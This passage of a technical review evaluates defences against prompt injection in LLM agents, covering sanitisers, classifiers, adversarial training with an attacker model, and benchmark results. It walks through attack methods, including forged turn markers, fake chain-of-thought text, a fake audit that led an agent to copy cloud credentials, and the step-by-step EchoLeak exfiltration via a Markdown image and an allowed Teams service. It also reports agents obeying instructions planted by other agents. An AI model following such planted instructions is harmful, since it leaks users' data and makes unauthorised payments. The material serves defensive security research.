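| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Success of "ignore your instructions" | Success of a message posing as the user's |
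|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 1.5% | 33.0% |
| Spotlighting | 56.5% | 1.9% | 34.8% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 40.2% | 1.4% | 19.8% |
| PI Detector (classifier) | 32.6% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 34.8% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| PromptArmor (deletion by a model) | 54.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Spotlighting had almost no downside here, but it didn't help. In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) found little more benefit with three other models on the same benchmark, as average attack success fell from 30.5% to 28.3%.

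The classifiers stopped more attacks, but the agent completed 17 to 25 percentage points fewer tasks even when nobody was attacking it. When a classifier wrongly flags a harmless email, the agent loses information it needs for the task. Lim and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. Their classifier cut the attack success rate to 6.0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 54.0% to 33.2%.

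PromptArmor did best in this comparison, but a rewriting defence is limited by the model that does the rewriting. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) tested PromptArmor with a small model of 8 billion parameters on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday writing tasks and questions, some with a short text attached. Depending on the wording of the attack, 12.5% to 58.2% of the planted instructions still worked.

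In a test of paraphrasing as a defence, the paraphrasing model itself carried out the planted instruction in 82.7% of cases. The second model often gave a safe-looking answer only because the text it received no longer contained the instruction. This does little harm if the paraphrasing model has no tools, but the agent may receive the result of the attacker's instruction instead of the email's content.

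Rewriting can also remove details that a task requires. AttriGuard, a system by He and colleagues, therefore lets the agent work from the original text and uses a rewritten copy only as a check. It blocks a tool call if the agent would not make a similar call after reading the rewritten copy. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, when there was no attack, the agent completed 70.6% of tasks with this method and 61.8% when it worked from the rewritten text alone. Attack success was 0% in both versions.

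### Deleting sentences that do not fit the task

Datta and colleagues' proposed defence, SONAR, deletes individual sentences without asking a chatbot to judge them. It uses a natural language inference model, which takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model outputs only these probabilities, so it cannot carry out an instruction in the text.

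Let I be the user's request and sᵢ the i-th sentence of the untrusted text. SONAR calculates:

> aᵢ = P(I supports sᵢ) − P(I contradicts sᵢ)
>
> cᵢ = P(sᵢ contradicts I)
>
> qᵢ = z(cᵢ) + z(−aᵢ)

The function z measures how many standard deviations a value is above the document's average. A high qᵢ means that the sentence conflicts with the request much more than the sentences around it do. This relative measure is useful because the raw values may be small. In a technical manual where most sentences have a contradiction score of about 0.01, a planted command with a score of 0.20 stands out, although a fixed threshold of 0.50 would miss it.

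The software marks a sentence as a seed if its q is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the document's average, or if the inference model classifies it as a command. It then deletes the seeds together with suspicious neighbours and sentences closely linked to them. In a test on AlpacaFarm, 25.5% of one kind of attack still worked when only the seeds were deleted, compared with 1.4% under the full method.

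On the AlpacaFarm benchmark, SONAR reduced attack success across five models from between 33% and 98% to at most 2.4%. The tests used 208 cases for each kind of attack, with one attempt per case. The table shows results from another benchmark, BIPIA, which plants instructions at any position in a text. Task score measures how well the answer addresses the user's request.

| BIPIA task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SONAR | Task score under attack, no defence | Task score under attack, SONAR |
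|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 32.5% | 2.0% | 51.0% | 66.5% |
| Questions about a text | 26.5% | 2.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% |
| Summaries | 32.0% | 0.0% | 45.5% | 69.3% |
| Computer code | 83.0% | 15.0% | 10.5% | 44.7% |

The task scores rose because an undefended model often devotes part of its answer to the attacker's request. Code was harder because it doesn't consist of ordinary sentences.

SONAR also damages clean text. If no sentence stands out, it deletes the most suspicious one anyway, in case an attack is well hidden. On AlpacaFarm this lowered the task score by about four points, but the score measures whether an answer addresses the request, so a wrong detail may not lower it. In a supplier's email, the deleted sentence might contain the account number or the payment date.

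The AlpacaFarm attacks were also easy to distinguish from the task because they all told the model to print the same irrelevant word. An attacker targeting an accounts assistant would write about payments. If the user asks the assistant to pay this month's invoices, a planted request to pay one more hardly contradicts that. The command detector might still flag the planted request, but it might also flag "please pay within 30 days" in a genuine invoice.

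### SPILLWAY: rules for text and a check on targets

Lim and colleagues combined a rule-based sanitiser with a separate check on each action's destination. Their system, SPILLWAY, relies on the structured data that many tools return. An email tool, for example, returns the sender's address in one field and the message in another. An attacker can write anything in the message, but usually has less control over the address and account fields.

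The sanitiser works before the model reads a tool result. It applies fixed rules, with no language model, to remove several kinds of text:

- forged markers for a new speaker's turn, and the text inside them
- text inside the template that AgentDojo uses for its standard attack
- sentences that address the agent about its task or dictate a tool call
- claims that a payee's account has changed, together with the new account number

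The target check works after the model has proposed an action. Let x be the recipient or account in the proposed call, T the text of the user's request, and F all the free text in the tool results. Let I be the set of addresses, accounts and similar values that tools have returned in the proper fields. Leaving aside some special cases, the lookup allows the call if:

> x ∈ T, or x ∈ I and x ∉ F

The lookup accepts a target only if the user named it, or if a tool returned it in the right kind of field and it doesn't also appear in free text. If an attacker can write only free text, the lookup will reject any target that appears in the attacker's text but not in the user's request. The wording around the target makes no difference, because the check compares only account numbers and addresses.

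The table applies the lookup to our own example of the pump company. The clerk has asked the assistant to pay Norvane but did not give an account number.

| Proposed account | Where the number appears | Decision of the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 9082 (attacker's) | Text of a forged email | Refuse |
| 4417 (genuine) | Account field of the supplier record | Allow |
| 4417 (genuine) | Supplier record and text of a genuine invoice | Refuse |
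| 9082 (attacker's) | Account field of a poisoned supplier record | Allow |

The third row is a false alarm. SPILLWAY recovers from some false alarms through fixed exceptions for targets that the user described indirectly, and through a language model that judges certain refused calls. The judge must find both that the user's request implies this recipient and that the user asked for this action. It never receives a call whose target was in text that the sanitiser classed as an instruction and removed.

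Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY with three models in the four AgentDojo settings, running each of 2,847 cases once. The standard attack succeeded in 30.5% of cases on average without a defence and in none with SPILLWAY. Under attack, the agents completed 47.4% of tasks with SPILLWAY and 41.7% without it. When there was no attack, using SPILLWAY lowered the completion rate slightly overall, from 54.0% to 52.2%, but in the Slack setting the rate fell from about 68% to 57% (our calculation).

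Tests of the separate parts, with a model called qwen3:8b, show that the target check provided most of the security:

- The target check without the judge or sanitiser already reduced attack success to zero in all four settings.
- Adding the sanitiser to the check raised the share of tasks completed under attack by 10.5 percentage points in the Slack setting and 10.0 in the travel setting. An agent that never reads the planted instruction doesn't waste effort on calls that the check will refuse.
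- Adding the judge without the sanitiser raised the share by 4.2 points in the banking setting, but the judge then approved a payment to the attacker's account.

The sanitiser was not tested alone, so nobody knows how many attacks it would stop without the target check. The check does not stop an agent from sending confidential material to a legitimate recipient or from repeating a false statement in its answer.

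### Rules fitted to a benchmark

One of the sanitiser's rules removes the exact template that AgentDojo's standard attack uses. Real attackers have no reason to use this template, so success against it is weak evidence that the sanitiser would stop other attacks. Lim and colleagues also tried three attacks from other sources, which are a better test.

The first, ChatInject, forges the marker for a new speaker's turn. With no defence, it succeeded in 24.5% of office cases and 64.8% of Slack cases. With SPILLWAY, it failed in all 665 cases. This rule should also work well in other systems, because a forged marker has to resemble a real one to be effective.

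The second set came from AutoDojo, a program that improves attack texts through repeated trials. An early version of SPILLWAY let through about 1% of 389 such attacks. The researchers used four of these cases to write new rules, including the one about changed bank accounts, and the final version stopped all 389. They then tested it on two new sets of 144 banking cases not used to write the rules. Two attacks succeeded in the first set and none in the second, although half the attack texts in the second were just the standard template.

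The third, PISmith, uses a model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks. With one attempt per case, it succeeded in 56.8% of cases without a defence and 0.6% with SPILLWAY. However, the agents completed only 26.3% of their tasks under this attack.

These results suggest that the whole system does not depend on the template. They are less informative about the sanitiser, because the target check was also running. The attack texts were written for other targets and replayed unchanged, so none were adapted to SPILLWAY. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the exceptions and the judge still need testing against adapted attacks.

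The rule about changed accounts matched nothing in AgentDojo's ordinary data, so its effect on legitimate work is also unknown. At a real company, the sanitiser would remove a genuine notice that a supplier has changed banks, and someone would have to find out about the change another way.

Before the target check can run on a new system, developers must declare which fields contain recipients and which tools only read data. Lim and colleagues did this for another benchmark, AgentDyn, and again found no payments or messages redirected to an attacker. An agent that works through a command line would be harder to protect because file contents, error messages and addresses all arrive as plain text.

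### How defences fare on other kinds of input

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied command-line agents of this type in *INFUSE*. They planted instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives, then had 19 models carry out 40 software tasks. Without a defence, an average of 19.6% of the 26,220 attacks succeeded, with each combination run once. The success rate varied by task, from 4.6% for an image-processing task to 51.6% for a technical-writing task.

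A planted instruction can look like a technical requirement. In one case, a fake security audit in the terminal output required an agent to check the cloud credentials before continuing. The agent read the credentials and copied them into a project file before returning to its task. A filter can't simply remove such requirements, because genuine error messages and installation guides also contain instructions on what to do next.

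The researchers compared defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks where agents were especially vulnerable. We calculated the rates for delimiters and paraphrasing from the reductions they report.

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Repeated instruction to follow only the user's task | 14.3% |
| Delimiters and a reminder around each tool result | 25.7% |
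| Paraphrasing | 41.9% |
| Llama Guard (classifier) | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard (classifier) | 43.8% |

Delimiters did much better here than spotlighting on AgentDojo. One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues added a reminder after every tool result, whereas Lim and colleagues put the instruction about delimiters in the opening prompt. The attacks and models also differed. Paraphrasing made two of the five models more vulnerable, by 2.5 and 4.9 percentage points. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard are classifiers for unsafe chat messages, which may explain why they missed many instructions that looked like ordinary technical text.

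The effect on useful work also varied by model. The repeated instruction raised one model's task score by 42.4 points and lowered another's by 16.9. Delimiters lowered Gemma-3-12B's score by 18.3 points but GPT-4o-mini's by only 3.6.

These rates are approximate because some defences were tested on fewer tasks than others, and because GPT-4o-mini classified which attacks had succeeded. When people checked a sample, they found that the model had missed 24 of 60 successful attacks. The rates also depend on the software around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% worked again.

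### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of these tests used fixed attack texts, but a real attacker can change a text that fails. To simulate such an attacker, He and colleagues adapted a method for testing defences that Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025. A model writes variations of the most promising attack texts. The software tries each one on the protected agent, scores how close it came to success and keeps a varied collection of the best for the next round. He and colleagues also gave the attacking model a description of the defence and a record of what the defence had blocked.

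The table shows results for 61 AgentDojo cases. The adaptive attacker had up to 200 attempts at each.

| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (classifier) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor (deletion by a model) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 29.5% |
| PromptArmor (deletion by a model) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 41.0% |
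| AttriGuard (rewritten copy as a check) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| AttriGuard (rewritten copy as a check) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 9.8% |

A score of zero against fixed texts is therefore weak evidence that a defence will resist a persistent attacker. This attacker had unusual advantages, such as knowing the user's task and seeing how the defence responded. An outsider who emails a company gets little or no feedback, but can practise on a private copy if the defence and a similar model are public. Attempts on the real system may also leave traces. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

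Datta and colleagues attacked a classifier called DataSentinel by adding 20 optimised tokens to each planted instruction. In the same test, DataSentinel detected every instruction without these tokens but missed 96.5% of those with them. The attack required full access to the classifier's weights.

Their adaptive attacks on SONAR succeeded in at most 2.4% of cases. However, the optimised version tried to lower only the contradiction score, one of SONAR's three signals. An attacker who optimised against all three at once might do better. SONAR's result is therefore less certain than AttriGuard's, although the percentage is lower.

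### How weak sanitisation can make poisoning worse

A filter that misses a small share of attacks may still fail against someone who can send many messages. If it catches 99% of planted instructions and an attacker sends 100 emails with different wordings, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the emails' chances are independent (our own calculation). One success can be enough when the agent saves the false information in its notes or in a shared knowledge base.

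A filter may also lead people to trust whatever gets past it. A company that believes it has stopped prompt injection may let its assistant make payments without a clerk's approval, and if the filter is weak, the company can end up more exposed than it would be with no filter. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to stop these attacks, since a product can only reduce the risk.

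Some methods also make false information look more reliable. Nguyen and colleagues prompted a model to paraphrase text as "neutral, factual information only" and to keep all numbers unchanged. If this worked as intended on a forged email about Norvane's bank account, the paraphrase would keep the number 9082 but lose the urgent tone that might have made a clerk suspicious. A safer rewriter would attribute the claim to its source, for example by writing that, according to the email, the account has changed.

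An attacker might even use a sanitiser to delete accurate information. SONAR's published algorithm deletes everything between the first and last seed in the text it receives. If that text contains several documents, obvious commands planted in the first and last documents could cause it to delete a genuine supplier record between them. A plain false statement outside that range might survive. We infer this from the algorithm, and nobody has reported testing such an attack.

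### A false account number with no instruction

A filter that removed every planted instruction would still pass a forged invoice that matches Norvane's usual one except for the account number, 9082 instead of 4417, because genuine invoices also request payment and an account number is not an instruction.

A parameterised query would not help either, because it only keeps data from being run as a command. It would store 9082 in the supplier record exactly as it appears on the invoice.

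The benchmarks provide little evidence about this kind of attack. He et al. excluded cases in which the user lets an outside document fully determine an action or one of its critical details, such as when a clerk tells an assistant to pay the attached invoice.

SPILLWAY comes closer to protecting the payment, because it would reject an account number that appears only in the text of the invoice. But many companies use software that reads invoices and enters their details in a database. Once that software has copied 9082 into the account field, the number comes from a trusted tool in the right kind of field, and the target check allows the payment.

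## Training models to ignore injected instructions

Besides using filters to change text before a model reads it, developers train the model to follow its user and to treat instructions in emails, web pages and tool results only as information. The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers expose the model to attacks and reward it for resisting them. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks may learn to resist those but remain vulnerable to new ones, so developers need a steady supply of new attacks.

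### Training the attacker and the defenders together

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company built to write injected instructions. GPT-Red learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that works and so makes it more likely in future. It trains alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when a defender follows an injected instruction or fails in some other way that the scenario counts as a success for the attacker. A defender earns a reward when it resists the attack and completes its user's task.

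Each scenario specifies which text GPT-Red controls, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email. In a scenario based on the pump company (our own example), the defender has to summarise the clerk's inbox, and GPT-Red writes one of the emails in it. The training could go like this:

1. GPT-Red writes an email meant to make the defender change a supplier's record, and observes what the defender does.
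2. If the defender changes the record, GPT-Red earns the reward. If the defender leaves the record alone and writes the summary, the defender earns it.
3. The training program adjusts the weights of both models, and GPT-Red tries again.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. The defender's reward also depends on finishing the task, because a model that refused to read any email would be safe from instructions injected there but useless. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's general abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests by default.

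OpenAI spent as much computation on GPT-Red, its attacker model, as on some of its largest post-training runs. It does not release GPT-Red, but it used the finished version to write injections for training GPT-5.6. Weaker versions had helped to train its production models since GPT-5.3. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, putting injections into simulated web content and rewarding Claude for recognising and refusing them, even when they look urgent or official.

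### How strong GPT-Red is

OpenAI tested whether GPT-Red could attack systems it had not trained on by rebuilding the test environments from a public competition, which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes. GPT-Red and human testers separately wrote attacks against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI does not report how many attempts each side had, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 also came out before OpenAI began training its models against these attackers, so the 84% measures GPT-Red's strength but does not show how vulnerable current models are.

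The result suggests that automated attackers have improved quickly. When Opus 4.5 was its newest model, Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could observe the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. This is only one system, but it shows that an attacker can develop an attack on a simulation and then use it on the real system.

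GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, was much harder to attack than its predecessors. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. That figure does not cover poisoned documents, which are indirect injections.

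### Results for recent models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that robustness to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% of queries in internal tests. Failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of 18 (our calculation). The tests use GPT-Red, and OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach, so the model may have learned to resist this attacker in particular.

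The security company Gray Swan provided an outside test. It runs public competitions in which people write injections against leading models, then removes duplicates and keeps the attacks that work on several models. It replays these attacks on other models in coding, tool use and computer use, where the agent clicks and types on a screen. The attacks aim to cause serious harm, such as stealing or destroying data or making unauthorised payments.

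Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results on 1,130 of these attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses an enlarged set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. OpenAI used almost the same set, with 1,810 attacks. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | July set | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
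| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

Astra is a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, but its 8.5% failure rate is higher than we would expect from its internal score. A failure rate of 0.21% per attempt gives at most about 3.1% over 15 attempts (our calculation). Gray Swan's human-written attacks probably include methods that GPT-Red does not use.

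Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in computer use, where attacks succeeded in 4.1% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in tool use. Anthropic announced the next version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so these figures are one release old.

After its agents organised an attack through a message board in July, OpenAI also tested whether agents obey instructions from other agents. It gave each agent a browsing task and access to a simulated message board that contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

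### Why 15 attempts are not 15 independent chances

If every attempt had the same chance of success, p, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Opus 5 failed in 0.2% of single attempts on the July set. With p = 0.2% and n = 15, the formula gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, but Anthropic reports 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the difference, because any value of p that rounds to 0.2% gives at least 2.2%.

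The main reason is that the 0.2% is an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty. Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of success in one scenario out of 25, and that attacks never work in the other 24 (our own example), which still gives an average of 0.2%. Over 15 attempts, the attacker has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in the weak scenario and none elsewhere, which averages out at 2.1%. Repeating an attack helps only where the model has a weakness. Many of the attacks are also similar, so a model that resists one will probably resist the next.

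In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, an automated attacker had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. All the successes were in one scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, we calculate that the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios.

The gap between the formula and the measurements grows with the number of attempts. The table adds older results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat. We calculated the fourth column.

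| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan (July) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan (July) | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan (earlier test) | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan (earlier test) | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

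The formula can also underestimate how often a real attacker will succeed. Gray Swan's benchmark replays finished attacks, so later attempts do not build on earlier failures, whereas a real attacker may learn from each one.

### Why these scores do not form one ranking

The same model can score very differently on different tests. The table shows results from four of Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, all with extended reasoning on. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

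| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Broken with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (July) | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use (July) | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing (July) | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Coding, stronger attacker (September) | 200 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Attack success rates of 0%, 0.56% and 91% are all accurate for Opus 5, depending on which result is reported. In the first row alone, attacks succeeded in 0.56% of attempts but 33% of scenarios. The rate per attempt is more relevant to a company whose assistant faces one random attack, and the rate per scenario is more relevant to a company with a persistent attacker.

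An agent's resistance to injected instructions also depends on its tools. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt worked 17.8% of the time.

The safeguards also differ between tests. In the coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic added probes, which check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction. In the browsing test, it used auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The zero in the table is therefore a result for the model and its safeguards together. In the Gray Swan tests, Anthropic left out its protections against injection, whereas OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which makes Fable 5.1's lead over Astra more impressive. However, contestants may have written some of the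 attacks against older OpenAI models, and those attacks could work better against Astra than against Claude.

When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request as possibly involving hacking or biological weapons, the product can pass it to an older model. This safeguard can make injected instructions more likely to succeed. In a September coding test with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, and 9.26% of all attempts succeeded. None of the attacks worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Switching to Opus 4.8 may also explain why the number of scenarios broken for Opus 5 rose from 13 in July to 27 in September, since Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 in the later test.

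Against the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 likewise had no failures on the 2,826 requests it answered itself, while 56.87% of all attempts succeeded through the older model. The classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and those it diverted may have contained the more dangerous attacks, so the result does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them all.

### Is the problem nearly solved?

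The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes the optimistic case, based on the absence of successful attacks in 129 browsing scenarios. A public challenge outside the laboratories also supports this view. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, with a short list of rules against obeying instructions in emails. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. Willison concludes that the developers' training appears to make these attacks much harder.

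Each of these results has limits. If the true failure rate in similar scenarios were 2.3%, a test of 129 scenarios would still find no failures about 5% of the time (our calculation). Anthropic describes the September version of the browsing test as a replay of attacks that testers had developed on Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to the newer models or to auto mode. In the email challenge, the attackers had to extract one secret that the rules specifically protected. The MemGhost emails described earlier were designed instead to plant a false memory, and a single email fully succeeded against the related model Sonnet 4.6 in about half of the foreground cases.

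Fixed tests also become less useful once models pass nearly every case. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for the model's August update, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 100% of a set of known attacks through connected services. GPT-5.3 Instant had already resisted 99.8%, and OpenAI retired the test in September. Yet the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20% of Gray Swan's cases within 15 attempts.

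The strongest evidence that the problem remains unsolved is the September coding test, in which Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios, although the model had looked robust two months earlier, and 18% of attempts still succeeded with the probes on. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers rarely have these advantages, but GPT-Red succeeded against the vending machine without them by practising on a copy.

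Small failure rates also matter when an attack is easy to repeat. If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 companies and it works 0.1% of the time, we would expect it to succeed against about ten of them, whether or not the attempts are independent (our own example). Anthropic wrote of its earlier browser results that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

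The best current models, with their safeguards, are probably robust enough against ordinary attackers for tasks such as summarising web pages, where a mistake is easy to correct. The evidence does not support relying on training alone for tasks such as payments, where a determined attacker has a lot to gain. Willison similarly advises against using these systems where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

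### False facts and hidden triggers

Training a model to ignore injected instructions does not teach it which facts to doubt. Like a filter for instructions, it gives no protection against a forged invoice whose only fault is a false account number. The training may even encourage the model to trust such an invoice, because the model earns its reward by completing the task, and most tasks require it to use what the documents contain. Developers could reward a model for checking new bank details against a second source, but the model would still need a source that the attacker has not changed.

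The training is also unlikely to remove a backdoor that a model learned in pretraining. GPT-Red generates its attacks without information about the trigger, so they would train the model against the backdoor only if one of them happened to contain the trigger. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a backdoor that ran commands survived post-training that included reinforcement learning. That post-training did not include practice against injections, so nobody knows how much such practice would have weakened the backdoor. But a trigger need not be an instruction, so learning to ignore injected instructions may do little against the backdoor.

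## Checking outputs and limiting what a misled model can do

Neither filters nor training stops every planted instruction. In a public competition with 272,000 attacks, each of the 13 leading models followed such instructions in 0.5% to 8.5% of attacks, according to *Bounded Agents* (2026). Engineers can therefore design the surrounding software on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model. They check the model's output before another program uses it and restrict what the model can do.

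### Model output as another program's input

A model's output is only text until another program acts on it. A database may run it as a query, a browser may render it as part of a web page, and payment software may process it as an order. An attacker who can influence the text can therefore reach those programs. Ordinary sanitisation works well on this output because each receiving program has a fixed grammar.

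| Receiving program | What misled output could do | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Return or delete every row | Parameterised query, where the model supplies only the values |
| Web page | Run a script in the reader's browser | Output encoding, which escapes characters such as angle brackets |
| Command line | Add a second command to the first | One fixed program that receives the output as plain data |
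| Link or image | Carry private data to an outside server in its address | Allow-list of destinations |
| Payment software | Pay a stranger or an absurd amount | Schema, spending limit and allow-list of payees |

A parameterised query works only if a programmer wrote the command in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) also discusses an agent that writes whole queries to answer questions such as which of two products will sell better. Such an agent can write any command, so the database's access rights have to provide the protection. If the agent's database account can only read certain tables, no query it writes can delete them.

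A schema formally describes the fields an output must contain and the type of each. Software can enforce a schema while the model is writing by allowing only tokens that keep the output valid. For example, a field can be limited to eight digits or to a list of suppliers. With the list, the model outputs only a supplier's name, such as "Norvane Castings", and ordinary code looks up the account number.

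An allow-list permits only what is on it, so its entries have to be specific. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a search-only tool instead of `find`, a common command for searching files, because `find` can also run code on the files it finds. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines an allow-list with a block-list and asks the user about any action on neither. The system derives some of the rules from the user's request before the agent calls any tool, and the user confirms them. On a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, it raised the share of attacks that failed from 62.1% to 89.5%, averaged over five models.

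### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security reported a flaw that let an outsider extract this data by sending one email. The flaw became known as EchoLeak and has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the attack got past each check:

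1. The email arrives. Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions misses it, because the text addresses the human recipient and never mentions an AI.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and the search fetches part of the email. The researchers had written a long email covering many workplace topics, so that some passage would match. Nothing keeps the stranger's text apart from the company's private documents.
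3. The model follows the instructions and puts the most sensitive information in its input into the address of a link to the attacker's server. An output filter removes outside links written in the usual form of Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. It misses an equivalent form that gives the address on a separate line.
4. The model writes an image instead of a link, using the same form. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee doesn't have to click on anything.
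5. The browser compares the image's address with an allow-list of websites, called a content security policy. The attacker's server is not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service is, and it fetches any address that a request gives it. The browser contacts Teams, and Teams passes the data to the attacker.

Copilot normally names its sources. The email avoided this by asking its "recipient" never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons.

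Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. According to the paper's second-hand account of the changes, Copilot now strips images and links of the overlooked form from outside content, and companies can restrict its use of external messages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

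The two output checks failed because of ordinary software faults. The link filter recognised fewer ways of writing a link than the program that displayed the answer. It could have found every address by using that program's parser. The content security policy allowed the Teams service but did not check where that service would send the data. Programmers can fix both faults completely, but there is no equivalent fix for the classifier.

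Where a check runs also matters. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to Gmail. The service's own servers sent the request carrying the stolen data, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not detect it.

Willison (2025) calls the combination behind EchoLeak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but not a false payment, which requires only hostile text and a payment tool.

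### The privileges of the person who wrote the text

According to Ravia, the central fault in EchoLeak was that an external email could reach internal data. This breaks the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system has only the access it needs. For language models, the principle leads to the strict rule that a model should have no more privileges while reading someone's text than that person has. A stranger cannot open the pump company's supplier records, so a model reading the stranger's email should not be able to open them either.

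If the input contains text from several people, the rule leaves only the privileges they all share (our own formulation):

> privileges = privileges(author 1) ∩ privileges(author 2) ∩ …

A clerk is allowed to read supplier records and prepare payments. A supplier is not allowed to do either, so the same restrictions apply to an assistant that has read the supplier's email.

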